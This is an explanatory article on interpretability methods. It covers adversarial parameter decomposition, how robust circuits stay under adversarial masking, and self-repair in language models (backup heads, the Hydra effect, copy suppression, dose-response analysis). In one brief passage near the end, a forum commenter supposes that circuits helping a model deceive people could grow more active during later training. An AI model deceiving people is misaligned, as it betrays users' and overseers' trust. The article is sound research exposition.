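The rule needs a list of parts to start from. Whole neurons and heads are a doubtful choice because many of them have several functions. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to learn a better list. It splits a model's weights into pieces while learning which pieces matter on each input.

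Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the original version from January 2025, looked for components that add up to the model's weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. It used gradients to estimate which components were needed for an input. Each component had as many weights as the whole model, so the method was practical only for very small networks. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from June 2025, used much smaller components. It trained a second network to predict which of them were needed for each input, and checked the predictions by switching off the others by random amounts. Its developers still worked mainly with toy models, though other researchers applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

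In April 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues, a group led from the interpretability company Goodfire, published adversarial parameter decomposition, which they used on all the layers of a small language model. It writes each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ + Δ

Each UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix. V combines the incoming activations into a single number, and U spreads that number over the outputs. Δ is the remainder, so the pieces and Δ always add up to the original matrix. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, because a matrix may hold more mechanisms than it has dimensions.

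For every piece and every token, a second network reads the model's activations and predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the piece has to stay fully on, and a value of 0 means that it should be possible to switch it off to any degree. The mask is

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1

so m always lies between g and 1. In the toy, the false account sets g to 0 for P and to 1 for Q and R, and r = 0.25 then produces the output of −1 that exposes it. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0, so the method can't hide any necessary computation there without being penalised.

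Switching off weights still involves choosing replacement values. A piece with a mask of 0 adds exactly zero to its matrix's output, and the method also uses every fraction between zero and the normal contribution. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they say the method has the advantage of avoiding this choice.

### Random and adversarial masks

Nobody can test every value of r, so the method tests a sample. Random sampling would be enough for the toy example, because if r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the false account gives an output with the wrong sign two-thirds of the time.

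Random sampling is much less reliable when there are many parts. Suppose an account omits 10,000 parts, half of which contribute +0.01 to the output and half −0.01. If parts are switched off at random, the remaining contributions nearly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.3 away from zero. But if only the negative parts are switched off, the sum is +50. Random sampling would practically never produce that combination.

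Adversarial sampling searches for the worst setting of r. It starts with some values of r, calculates how the output error changes with each of them, moves them all in the direction that increases the error, resets any that have left the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. In the toy example, a search that starts anywhere strictly between 0 and 1 ends up near the worst setting, r = 0.25.

Both kinds of sampling are part of the training objective, which has five terms:

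| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the model's output under adversarial masks | 0.5 | The worst combinations should do little harm |
| KL divergence under random masks | 0.5 | Typical combinations should do little harm |
| Sum of gᵖ over all pieces | 0.0002 | Few pieces should matter on any token |
| Sum of gᵖ × log₂(1 + F) | 0.0001 | No piece should do several unrelated jobs |
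| Mean squared size of Δ | 10⁷ | The pieces should add up to the original weights |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the third term behave increasingly like a count of the pieces in use. F is the total of gᵖ for a piece over all the tokens in a batch. The fourth term favors splitting a piece that does two jobs. For example, if one piece matters on eight tokens, four for each job, the term equals 8 × log₂9, or about 25.4. With two separate pieces that matter on four tokens each, it equals 2 × 4 × log₂5, or about 18.6.

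The adversary updates its values of r only three times per training step, but it keeps them from one batch to the next, so they can keep improving. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues run a fresh search with more steps.

### Why the rule should stop a method from inventing parts

Without the rule, a decomposition can score perfectly on the usual test and still explain nothing about the model. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate component for every input in the dataset, each built to produce the right output on its own input. This is a lookup table, which someone could build without examining how the model works.

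A network with a single weight is enough to show how the rule excludes this. Let the output be 2 times the input, and suppose there are two inputs, A and B. The spurious decomposition has a component of 2 for A, another component of 2 for B, and a remainder of −2, which makes the total come to 2. On input A:

| Components on | Effective weight |
|---|---|
| A's component | 2 |
| A's component, B's component and the remainder | 2 |
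| A's component and B's component | 4 |
| A's component and the remainder | 0 |

The account passes with everything else off and with everything on. It fails in between.

The same property lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs, which was difficult when they chose parts afresh for each input. Suppose the parts in S₁ explain the output on one input and those in S₂ explain it on another. If both explanations follow the rule, switching on all the parts in S₁ and S₂ together will still give the right output on both inputs, because adding parts that are unimportant for an input does not make its output wrong. In principle, researchers could keep merging explanations this way until they covered a whole kind of behaviour.

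### How well the decomposition holds up

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights, which they had trained on a large collection of English text and code. They left out the weights that convert tokens to activations and back, so the decomposition covers about 28 million weights. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 were live at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. An average token used 205 of these live pieces, or 2.1%.

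They then compared the masked model's loss on new text with the original's. A lower loss means better predictions. They also converted each loss into a share of the original's training compute, so 10% means the masked model predicts as well as the original did after a tenth of its training.

| Pieces left on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
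| Important pieces on, others at random levels | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Every piece scaled by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training. The middle rows also show that the "unimportant" pieces have some effect, because leaving them on at random levels gives a clearly lower loss than switching them all off.

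Adversarial masks are a harder test. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for them on 128 texts of 512 tokens, requiring the adversary to use the same settings for every text. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. The model chooses among 50,277 tokens, and giving them all the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore makes the predictions much worse than equal probabilities would be, so the decomposition fails the rule as stated.

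The decomposition does better than the alternatives in some respects, though. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained an otherwise identical one without the adversarial term, it performed much worse with the unimportant pieces mostly off. They also varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, and the method still used about 6,500 to 7,000, by a slightly different definition of "live". If it were fitting narrow pieces to particular inputs, it would probably have used more when more were available.

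Transcoders, the main comparison in the paper, did use it. A transcoder is a second network that imitates one of the model's MLP blocks using many features, few of which are active at once. Olah (2025) cautions in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that such a network may produce the right output by a different mechanism from the block it imitates, much as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list.

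Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to preserve the model's final output while each one received the original model's activations. With those activations, the best of them raised the model's loss by only 0.18. When each transcoder instead received activations that earlier transcoders had already altered, the transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered activations did badly on the original ones, apparently because they had learned to correct one another's errors as well as to imitate the model. The parameter decomposition did worse than the best transcoder did on original activations, but it raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 with either kind.

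### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to compare circuits found with and without adversarial masks. For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the pieces fixed and searched for new importance values on this prompt alone, with as few important pieces as possible while keeping the probability of "her" high. One search used random and adversarial masks. Another used only the importance values themselves as masks, which is close to ordinary pruning.

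| | Adversarial search | Plain search |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces in the circuit | 150 | 6 |
| Probability of "her" with the importance values as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Probability with random masks on the rest | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Probability with adversarial masks on the rest | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to understand. Four of its pieces carry the subject's gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Nearly all six are also among the pieces with the strongest effects in the larger circuit. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of them from the full model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The six-piece circuit also works for "The lady lost".

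The circuit leaves out the pieces that suppress other continuations. An adversary that controls those pieces can make "her" almost impossible in four steps. A search with random masks alone found a circuit of 14 pieces, but adversarial masks again pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

The small circuits often do the task better than the model, reaching almost 100%, and Bushnaq and colleagues take this as further evidence that they are unfaithful. It is a mismatch, as any faithfulness score above 100% is. But the 150-piece circuit also beats the model, by a wider margin, when the importance values serve as masks, so only the adversarial masks distinguish the two kinds of circuit. Both kinds likely beat the model because the searches rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a probability close to 0.586, which encouraged dropping pieces that favoured other words.

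A test on another prompt is more convincing because it involves the original model. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The adversarial search kept 158 pieces, including five that write the output of the layer-1 attention heads at the last token. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the layer-1 attention output pieces at that position from the original model, the probability fell to 0.015, so the model depends on them. When they removed these pieces from the circuit, the probability stayed at about 1.000 with plain masks but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks, so only the adversarial test reproduced the original model's dependence on them.

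The larger circuit is still incomplete. Adversarial masks lowered the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443 after just four steps, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to work out what all 150 pieces do. They traced the strongest connections between pieces by multiplying each piece's activation by the rate at which it affects the next. This shows where information flows on one prompt, but not the function that turns one activation into another.

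### What follows for earlier circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects any method that looks for important parts by masking the rest without an adversary, which would include a large share of published circuits. In a forum post about the paper, they say a little more cautiously that the result casts "some doubt" on the circuits that most other methods find.

The reasoning behind this is sound. Any search that rewards a small circuit for producing the right output in one setting tends to drop parts that cancel each other out or only restrain the output, and the argument doesn't depend on those parts being pieces of weight matrices. But the experiments give only weak support for such a broad claim. They cover a handful of prompts in one small model, and Bushnaq and colleagues tested circuits they had made themselves rather than published ones.

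Earlier circuits may be less fragile. A search on one prompt with hundreds of small pieces to choose from has many chances to find a combination that works by luck. The circuit for the missing-name task consists of 26 whole heads that had to work on average over many sentences, and researchers had examined most of those heads individually. However, that circuit's score changed a lot when the replacement value or the unit of removal changed, as one would expect if the omitted heads matter.

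A rough form of the rule is easy to apply to an existing circuit. A researcher can set each omitted head to a random point between its mean and its normal output, rather than holding it at its mean, then repeat this many times and record the worst result as well as the average. An adversarial search takes more computing power, but for a circuit of heads it needs only one adjustable number per omitted head.

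### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring a circuit to pass the test for every combination is too strict. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, as long as only a few are in use at a time. The idle circuits still add a little noise to the output. This noise is normally harmless because it largely cancels, but an unrestricted adversary can switch off every source of negative noise and keep all the positive ones, as in the example with 10,000 parts. Under the strict rule, all 10,000 parts would count as important and no short explanation would be possible.

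This is awkward because the 10,000 small contributions differ from the cancelling pair of +3 and −3 only in size and number. The rule doesn't specify how small or numerous cancelling contributions must be to count as noise.

The practical remedy is to restrict the adversary, which in the evaluation had to use the same settings for all 128 texts. The noise in one text is unrelated to the noise in another, so settings tuned to one text should do little harm to the rest, while a real defect in the decomposition should show up in many of them. A search on a single prompt can't use this restriction, so for the "princess" circuits the adversary controlled only the pieces that already had some importance on that prompt, and the others got random masks.

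Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which combinations of parts someone might want to switch off. For example, someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology would switch off the parts that matter for biology and need the model to behave normally on everything else. That selection is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text, and if it did, the damage would be confined to that text. This standard is sensible for editing a model but less obviously right for explaining how it computes an answer, because the many weak influences are part of that computation, even if a short account has to leave them out.

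The claim that a circuit "survives adversarial masks" means little by itself. The same decomposition looked fairly robust after 20 steps and not at all robust after 160. Anyone who reports such a result needs to give the number of steps, the parts the adversary controlled, and whether the adversary had to use the same settings on many inputs.

### Limits and criticism

The adversary is simple, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect a better search to do more damage. They also point out that the test may be too strict in another way, because each rank-one piece has its own mask even though several pieces may belong to one mechanism. If the parts that contribute +3 and −3 were two halves of the same mechanism, it would make more sense to switch them on and off together, and as a unit they would count as unimportant. The method groups pieces into mechanisms only after training, during which the masks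 treat them as separate.

Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and it can use the text after each token as well as the text before. A network of that size could do part of the model's computation itself by switching on just the right pieces for each token. This would be impossible if the decomposition obeyed the rule perfectly, because the output would not depend on whether the unimportant pieces were on or off. But the decomposition obeys the rule only roughly, so some of this may be happening.

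Repeated runs do not agree very well either. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the decomposition several times from different random starting points and matched each piece with the most similar one from another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity of whole pieces was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case runs should not be expected to agree. That may be true, but then two people could apply the same method to the same model and get different lists of parts.

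In the paper on stochastic parameter decomposition, mechanisms split into spurious fragments when the penalty on importance was high. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this mostly to a mathematical error that let importance values fall below zero.

One reader of the forum post objected that the method depends on each piece mattering for only a small share of tokens, and guessed that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens. Circuits that help a model deceive people, for example, might be active on few tokens during initial training but much more often in later training. One author replied that the method can find pieces that matter on many tokens, such as two that together make attention heads look at the previous token. Each of them matters on more than 96% of tokens. But the author conceded that several circuits in the same layer would be hard to separate if all of them were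 in use on every token. This is because the masks never switch off a piece with an importance of 1, so if two circuits always have that importance, no test runs one without the other.

There is little outside evidence so far, and there seems to be no independent replication. Bushnaq and colleagues report in the paper that changing a single piece by hand made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face, but they say they picked a favourable example, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, used the published pieces to control what the same model learned during further training. Results improved once its author trained only the one piece whose description mentioned only German, which suggests that the description was roughly right. Because the project reused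 the published decomposition, it doesn't show whether a new run, or a run on a larger model, would produce equally usable pieces.

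## Checking whether other parts compensate for a removal

A part of a network can contribute a lot to the output in every ordinary run and still look unimportant when we switch it off. Switching it off changes the input to later parts, and their outputs may change in a way that restores some of what was lost. Researchers call this self-repair, although later parts can do it by applying their usual rules to the changed input, without the network detecting any damage.

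In the toy network, Q compensates when P is removed. For u = +1, P adds 1 to the output y in an ordinary run. If we hold P at its mean of 3, y falls only from 0.5 to 0, because Q was subtracting half of P's signal and now has nothing to subtract. An experimenter who saw only the drop of 0.5 would underestimate P's contribution by half.

### Direct and total effects

The total effect of replacing a part's output is the change in the network's output when all later parts recalculate as usual. The direct effect is the change when every other part keeps the output it had in the intact run. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount repaired as the difference:

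self-repair = total effect − direct effect

With P at its mean and Q still at −0.5, y is −0.5, so the direct effect is −1. The total effect is −0.5, so the amount repaired is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a similar example, in which a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts have repaired about 0.3.

Direct effects are quick to calculate in a language model. Each attention head and MLP block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the logits are a linear function of the final total, apart from a normalisation step that rescales it. If we hold the rescaling fixed, we can calculate a part's direct contribution to any token's logit with one multiplication.

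The formula is informative only for parts with a large direct effect. A head that detects the second "John" in a sentence works almost entirely through later heads, so its direct effect is close to zero even though removing it does a lot of damage. The formula then gives a negative number, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage in later parts of the network rather than as repair.

The amount repaired also depends on the replacement value. If we zero P instead, the direct effect is −4 and the total effect is 0, so the repair seems complete. Half of it comes from Q, whose output rises from −0.5 to 1.5, and the other half from R, which does nothing on ordinary inputs.

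### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022, when they switched off the name movers, the heads that copy the right name in the missing-name task. GPT-2 small still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, because several later heads, which they called backup name movers, copied it more strongly than before. Two other heads, the negative name movers, normally make the right name less likely, and this effect weakened after the removal.

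Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much compensation can hide the effect of a removal. On their prompts, removing the three name mover heads lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, which makes the main heads of the circuit look marginal. But the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

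Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had made the model tolerate missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They switched off one layer at a time by substituting values from 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer before and after each removal.

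McGrath and colleagues expected removing a layer to do at least as much damage as losing that layer's own contribution, since later layers might also break. For most layers and prompts, it did less. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less after a removal. Together, the two responses made up for about 70% of the loss at middle layers.

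McGrath and colleagues use two small equations to show why erasure and backup are hard to tell apart. Let a part output x, which normally equals the input signal u and is 0 when the part is removed. The network's output is y = x + f, where f comes from a later part. If f is always −x, the later part erases whatever the first part writes, so y is always 0. If f is 0 when the first part is present and u when it is removed, the later part acts as a backup, so y is always u. Removing the first part has zero total effect on y in both networks, even though the first part normally supplies all of y in the backup network and has no influence on it in the erasure network.

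The 7-billion-weight model showed both patterns. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when an early layer was removed. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, nearly all the response came from MLP layers erasing less than they had before.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of the negative name movers does. They studied this head, number 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text as well as on the missing-name task. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may favour "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions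 remained.

In the missing-name task, the name movers make "Mary" the likely answer and the head suppresses "Mary". When the name movers are switched off, the head has less to suppress, so the logit difference partly recovers. To measure how much of the recovery this explains, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference with the name movers on and off. They then divided each head's change by the sum of all the changes. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total.

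Most of the rest came from backup heads. When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to that name more and lower its logit, while backup heads attend to it less and so copy it less. Removing the name movers makes the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more, and both changes help the right answer.

McDougall and colleagues know fairly well what the negative heads respond to, but they are less sure what the backups respond to. Removing the name movers changes the backups' input, and the researchers deleted the component of that change that represents the predicted name. Most backups still responded about as strongly, so they must depend on some other signal that the name movers write.

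### Self-repair in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs outside such narrow tasks. They ran several families of models on ordinary text, up to a million tokens per model, and switched off one attention head at a time by replacing its output with resampled values. Because a head usually matters to few predictions, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

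For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the head's removal, but usually only in part. The amount of repair for the same head varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens the model recovered almost nothing, and on others it did better without the head than with it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation or follow simple rules.

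Some of the repair does not involve any other head or neuron. Before the logits are calculated, the normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to some lower value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the removal affects nothing else,

total effect = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

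Suppose the right token's logit is 10, removing the head has a direct effect of −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The total effect is then 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31, so a 2% change in the scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 drop. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, 99% when it was replaced with the mean, and 100% when it was replaced with zero.

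They estimate the contribution of normalisation at about 30% and say that the figure is only a rough indication. They calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect, capped between 0 and 100% for each token, but their summary presents it as a share of the repair, which makes it easy to misread.

Individual neurons that normally counteract the head accounted for another part of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect. However, different neurons compensated on different text. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important in more than 16% of cases, so a list of compensating neurons from one set of prompts may be useless for another.

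Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair interferes less with finding a circuit than with measuring how much each part contributes. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so even a badly underestimated head may still stand out. This argument holds only when the repair is partial. In the missing-name task, self-repair hides most of the three name movers' importance.

### Removing the main heads first

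Gong and colleagues propose a way to find backups that measurements on the intact model miss. A researcher supplies a set S of parts already known to matter, and their method, conditional co-ablation, ranks the others by how much more they matter once S is gone:

1. Switch off each candidate alone and measure the change in the model's logits.
2. Switch off S and record the new logits.
3. With S still off, switch off each candidate as well and measure the further change.
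4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3, and rank the candidates by the result.

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities in the intact model and averaged over prompts. This measure doesn't require specifying which answer is right, and raising every logit equally counts as no change.

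The method was tested on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S. The task was to find, among the remaining 141 heads, the eight that Wang and colleagues had listed as backups. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What the ranking uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
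| Best of the other measures on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Change in the head's direct contribution to the right name | 0.971 |

The last measure's high score is partly circular, because using it requires knowing which two names to compare, and it resembles the method Wang and colleagues originally used to identify the backups. The comparison between 0.758 and 0.941 is more interesting, because looking only at the damaged model doesn't distinguish heads that became important after the removal from heads that always were.

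The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those at similar depths to the name movers whose removal did similar damage. When they removed each of the 16 best-matching sets instead of the name movers, the AUC averaged 0.40, down from 0.941. Holding the normalisation fixed while removing the name movers raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain why the backups stand out.

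Freezing the heads is a better test of what they do. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact run, which stops them from responding. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the eight documented backups were frozen instead and 0.27 for eight random heads. The highest-ranked heads therefore account for much of the repair, and they can't all be the documented backups, since freezing those has a smaller effect.

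But the ranking is based on how much importance heads gain, so it can miss heads that repair the output by no longer opposing the removed head. In the toy network with mean replacements, removing Q alone changes y by 0.5. Once P is off, Q outputs 0, so removing it changes nothing. Q's growth is therefore negative, even though Q is responsible for all the repair. Freezing Q does reveal its role, because y falls to −0.5 instead of 0 if Q keeps subtracting 0.5. The copy-suppression head would probably rank low for the same reason.

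The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the ranking with the repair they measured by freezing heads one at a time, in 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism. The ranking matched the measured repair better than chance in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random ones. On five of the eight, it also worked better than adding the model's next most relevant heads for the task, which is a harder control.

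### Removal as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation after all. On this account, the parts that seem to compensate already oppose the removed part in every ordinary run, and the removal releases this opposition.

To test the idea, they vary how much of a part's signal they remove. They take two prompts x and x′ that call for opposite answers. Let a(x) and a(x′) be the part's normal outputs on them, m the midpoint between the two outputs, and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the part's output on x with a value v is then a dose of

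λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 is the part's normal output, −1 is its output on the opposite prompt, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither answer. Doses between −1 and +1 stay within the range the part covers on the pair of prompts.

In the toy example with u = +1, a(x) is 4 and a(x′) is 2, so m is 3 and Δ is −2. Zeroing P is a dose of 2 × (3 − 0)/(−2) = −3, which is far outside the natural window and reverses and triples P's signal. With u = −1, zeroing P is instead a dose of +3, which triples the signal without reversing it.

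Ahmad and colleagues show that the other common replacements are no better controlled. Replacing a part's output with its mean gives a dose of about 0 on average if both answers are equally common. But the dose can be large on a pair where the part's two normal outputs are close together, because Δ is small. It reached a magnitude of 5.1 in their data. For one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, mean replacement fell outside the natural window on 40% of pairs. A value drawn from a balanced set of matched prompts gives a dose near +1 or near −1, at random.

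At each dose they measure how much a later part r contributes to the right answer. They replace r's output with the one it has on the opposite prompt, where the first part receives the mirror-image dose, and record how much of the model's preference for the right answer disappears. Their law says that this contribution, E, changes along a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what r contributes when the first part carries no signal, and γ is the strength of the link between them. If γ is negative, r contributes more as the signal is removed, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, they call it a relay. For u = +1, the toy gives:

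| What P outputs | Dose λ | Q's contribution | R's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (normal) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 (mean) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (value from u = −1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (zero) | −3 | 3 | 2 |

Q follows the law exactly, with own = 0 and γ = −1. R doesn't, because it contributes nothing until the dose falls below −2.

### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge whether statements were true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion weights and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single fact. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons that accounted for a large part of the judgement. Replacing these neurons' outputs with those from the other statement in the pair reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57%.

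They then measured 81 later units, mostly single neurons, which they call directions because each one writes along a fixed direction in the residual stream. They had used the weights alone to choose units that raise or lower the logits of words connected with truth or falsehood. The slope γ was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81, and 52 of these were counterweights. One neuron in the Qwen model has an own value of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. On the fitted line, it contributes about −2.9 in an ordinary run and −1.8 at a dose of 0, so it still opposes the right answer after the removal, but less strongly.

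Ahmad and colleagues say that the 68 directions follow the law, but their criterion tests only whether the slope differs from zero, not whether the response is straight. They tested straightness separately by fitting each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and comparing it with the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The line explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model, and the typical error was at most 9% of the direction's range.

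Because these new doses lie between the old ones, any smooth curve would predict the responses well, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. They report that a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error. The bend is small, and allowing for it hardly changes the slopes. The tests are therefore evidence against a part suddenly switching on partway through the natural window, but they do not favor a straight line over other smooth curves. Most responses level off beyond a dose of −1, and Ahmad and colleagues claim only that the law holds for doses between −1 and 1.

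Slopes also tend to be steeper for directions whose input weights line up more closely with what the core neurons write, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the idea that the link exists before anyone intervenes. But alignment predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so the correlation with slope isn't specific evidence about compensation.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons where Ahmad and colleagues measured its effect. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's findings, because swapping in another natural value does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting a head does.

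The test on the missing-name circuit matters more for the history of self-repair because other researchers had chosen the task and the heads. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose to two of the name movers and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Wang and colleagues had classed five of them as backups. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

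Of the three heads without reliable slopes, two barely responded. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became almost straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the copy-suppression head. This makes sense, because once one head has suppressed a name, the other has less left to suppress. The count of seven heads with reliable slopes depends on how the analysis is done. With different reference values, all ten heads had reliable slopes, and without the measurements at the normal dose, only five of the seven did.

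### Switching on or letting go

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads in GPT-2 small as dormant until name movers are removed, while Ahmad and colleagues describe several of the same heads as counterweights that were active all along. Gong and colleagues' own numbers fit the word "dormant" poorly, because the backups contributed 0.57 before the removal and their contribution grew step by step as more name movers were removed.

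The term "counterweight" can also mislead, because a negative slope means that a part contributes more when the signal weakens, not that it opposes the right answer in ordinary runs. One unit in the Mistral model has an own value of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it supports the right answer at the normal dose and supports it slightly more after the removal. A backup head fits the same pattern if it copies a name weakly while the name movers are working and more strongly when they aren't. Ahmad and colleagues' claim that the link already exists is therefore better supported than their claim that the compensating parts already oppose the answer.

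Removing the compensating part along with the main part helps to show whether the compensating part supplies the answer or merely stops opposing it. If Q is removed along with P, y is still 0, because Q had only stopped opposing the answer. Removing the backups along with the name movers does much more damage than removing the name movers alone, so the backups must be supplying the name.

Joint removal can't show whether the response is gradual or needs a trigger, because a head that supplies the answer might do so either way. Doses slightly below the normal +1 can show this. If the link is always active, weakening the signal slightly produces a small, proportional response, whereas a true backup would do nothing until the signal fell below some level. The smallest reduction in these experiments was to a dose of 0.5, so they could have missed a trigger very close to the normal dose, although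 the responses at lower doses make this unlikely for the units measured.

Researchers can also test for compensation on ordinary prompts, without intervening on the network, because the name movers contribute more on some sentences than on others. If the link between the name movers and the backups is always active, the backups should contribute more on sentences where the name movers contribute less, after controlling for features of the sentence that affect both.

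Rushing and Nanda suggest that the trigger might be a signal, left by earlier parts, that some task needs doing. The first capable head could do the task and cancel the signal. If we remove that head, the signal stays and a later head acts on it. In support, they report that the backup heads start copying names when they receive the input that the name movers normally read. They also mention evidence against the idea, such as some basic kinds of head that nothing seems to replace. If the earlier head cancels the signal only partly, the response would also be gradual, so this account and the dose account may describe the same circuit.

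For the missing-name circuit and the true/false task, the evidence favours gradual links that exist in the intact model, but this doesn't extend to self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions recognisably connected to truth or falsehood and did not test tasks in which a model writes longer answers. They say their results don't rule out parts that activate only after a removal. They also don't explain why repair varies so much between tokens in ordinary text, though uncontrolled doses could account for some of the variation.

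### A procedure for finding compensation

Someone who has switched off a part and seen little change can check for compensation as follows:

1. Calculate the part's direct effect and its total effect on each prompt, using the same replacement value. A direct effect much larger than the total effect suggests repair. If both are small, the part may really be unimportant, or it may work through later parts that have backups of their own.
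2. Repeat the removal with the normalisation fixed at its values from the intact run. Any repair that disappears was only rescaling.
3. With the part still off, hold each later part in turn at its output from the intact run. If the behaviour gets worse, that later part was carrying some of the repair. Unlike a ranking by growing importance, this also finds parts like Q.
4. Remove the part together with the later parts found in step 3, and compare the damage with that of the separate removals. Much greater damage means that the later parts were supplying the answer, and they belong in any account of how the model copes without the first part.
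5. Move the part's output gradually from its normal value towards its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, starting with small steps. Record whether the later parts respond from the beginning or only past some point. Where no matched prompt exists, the part's mean can serve as the end point, though the doses will then not be comparable between prompts.

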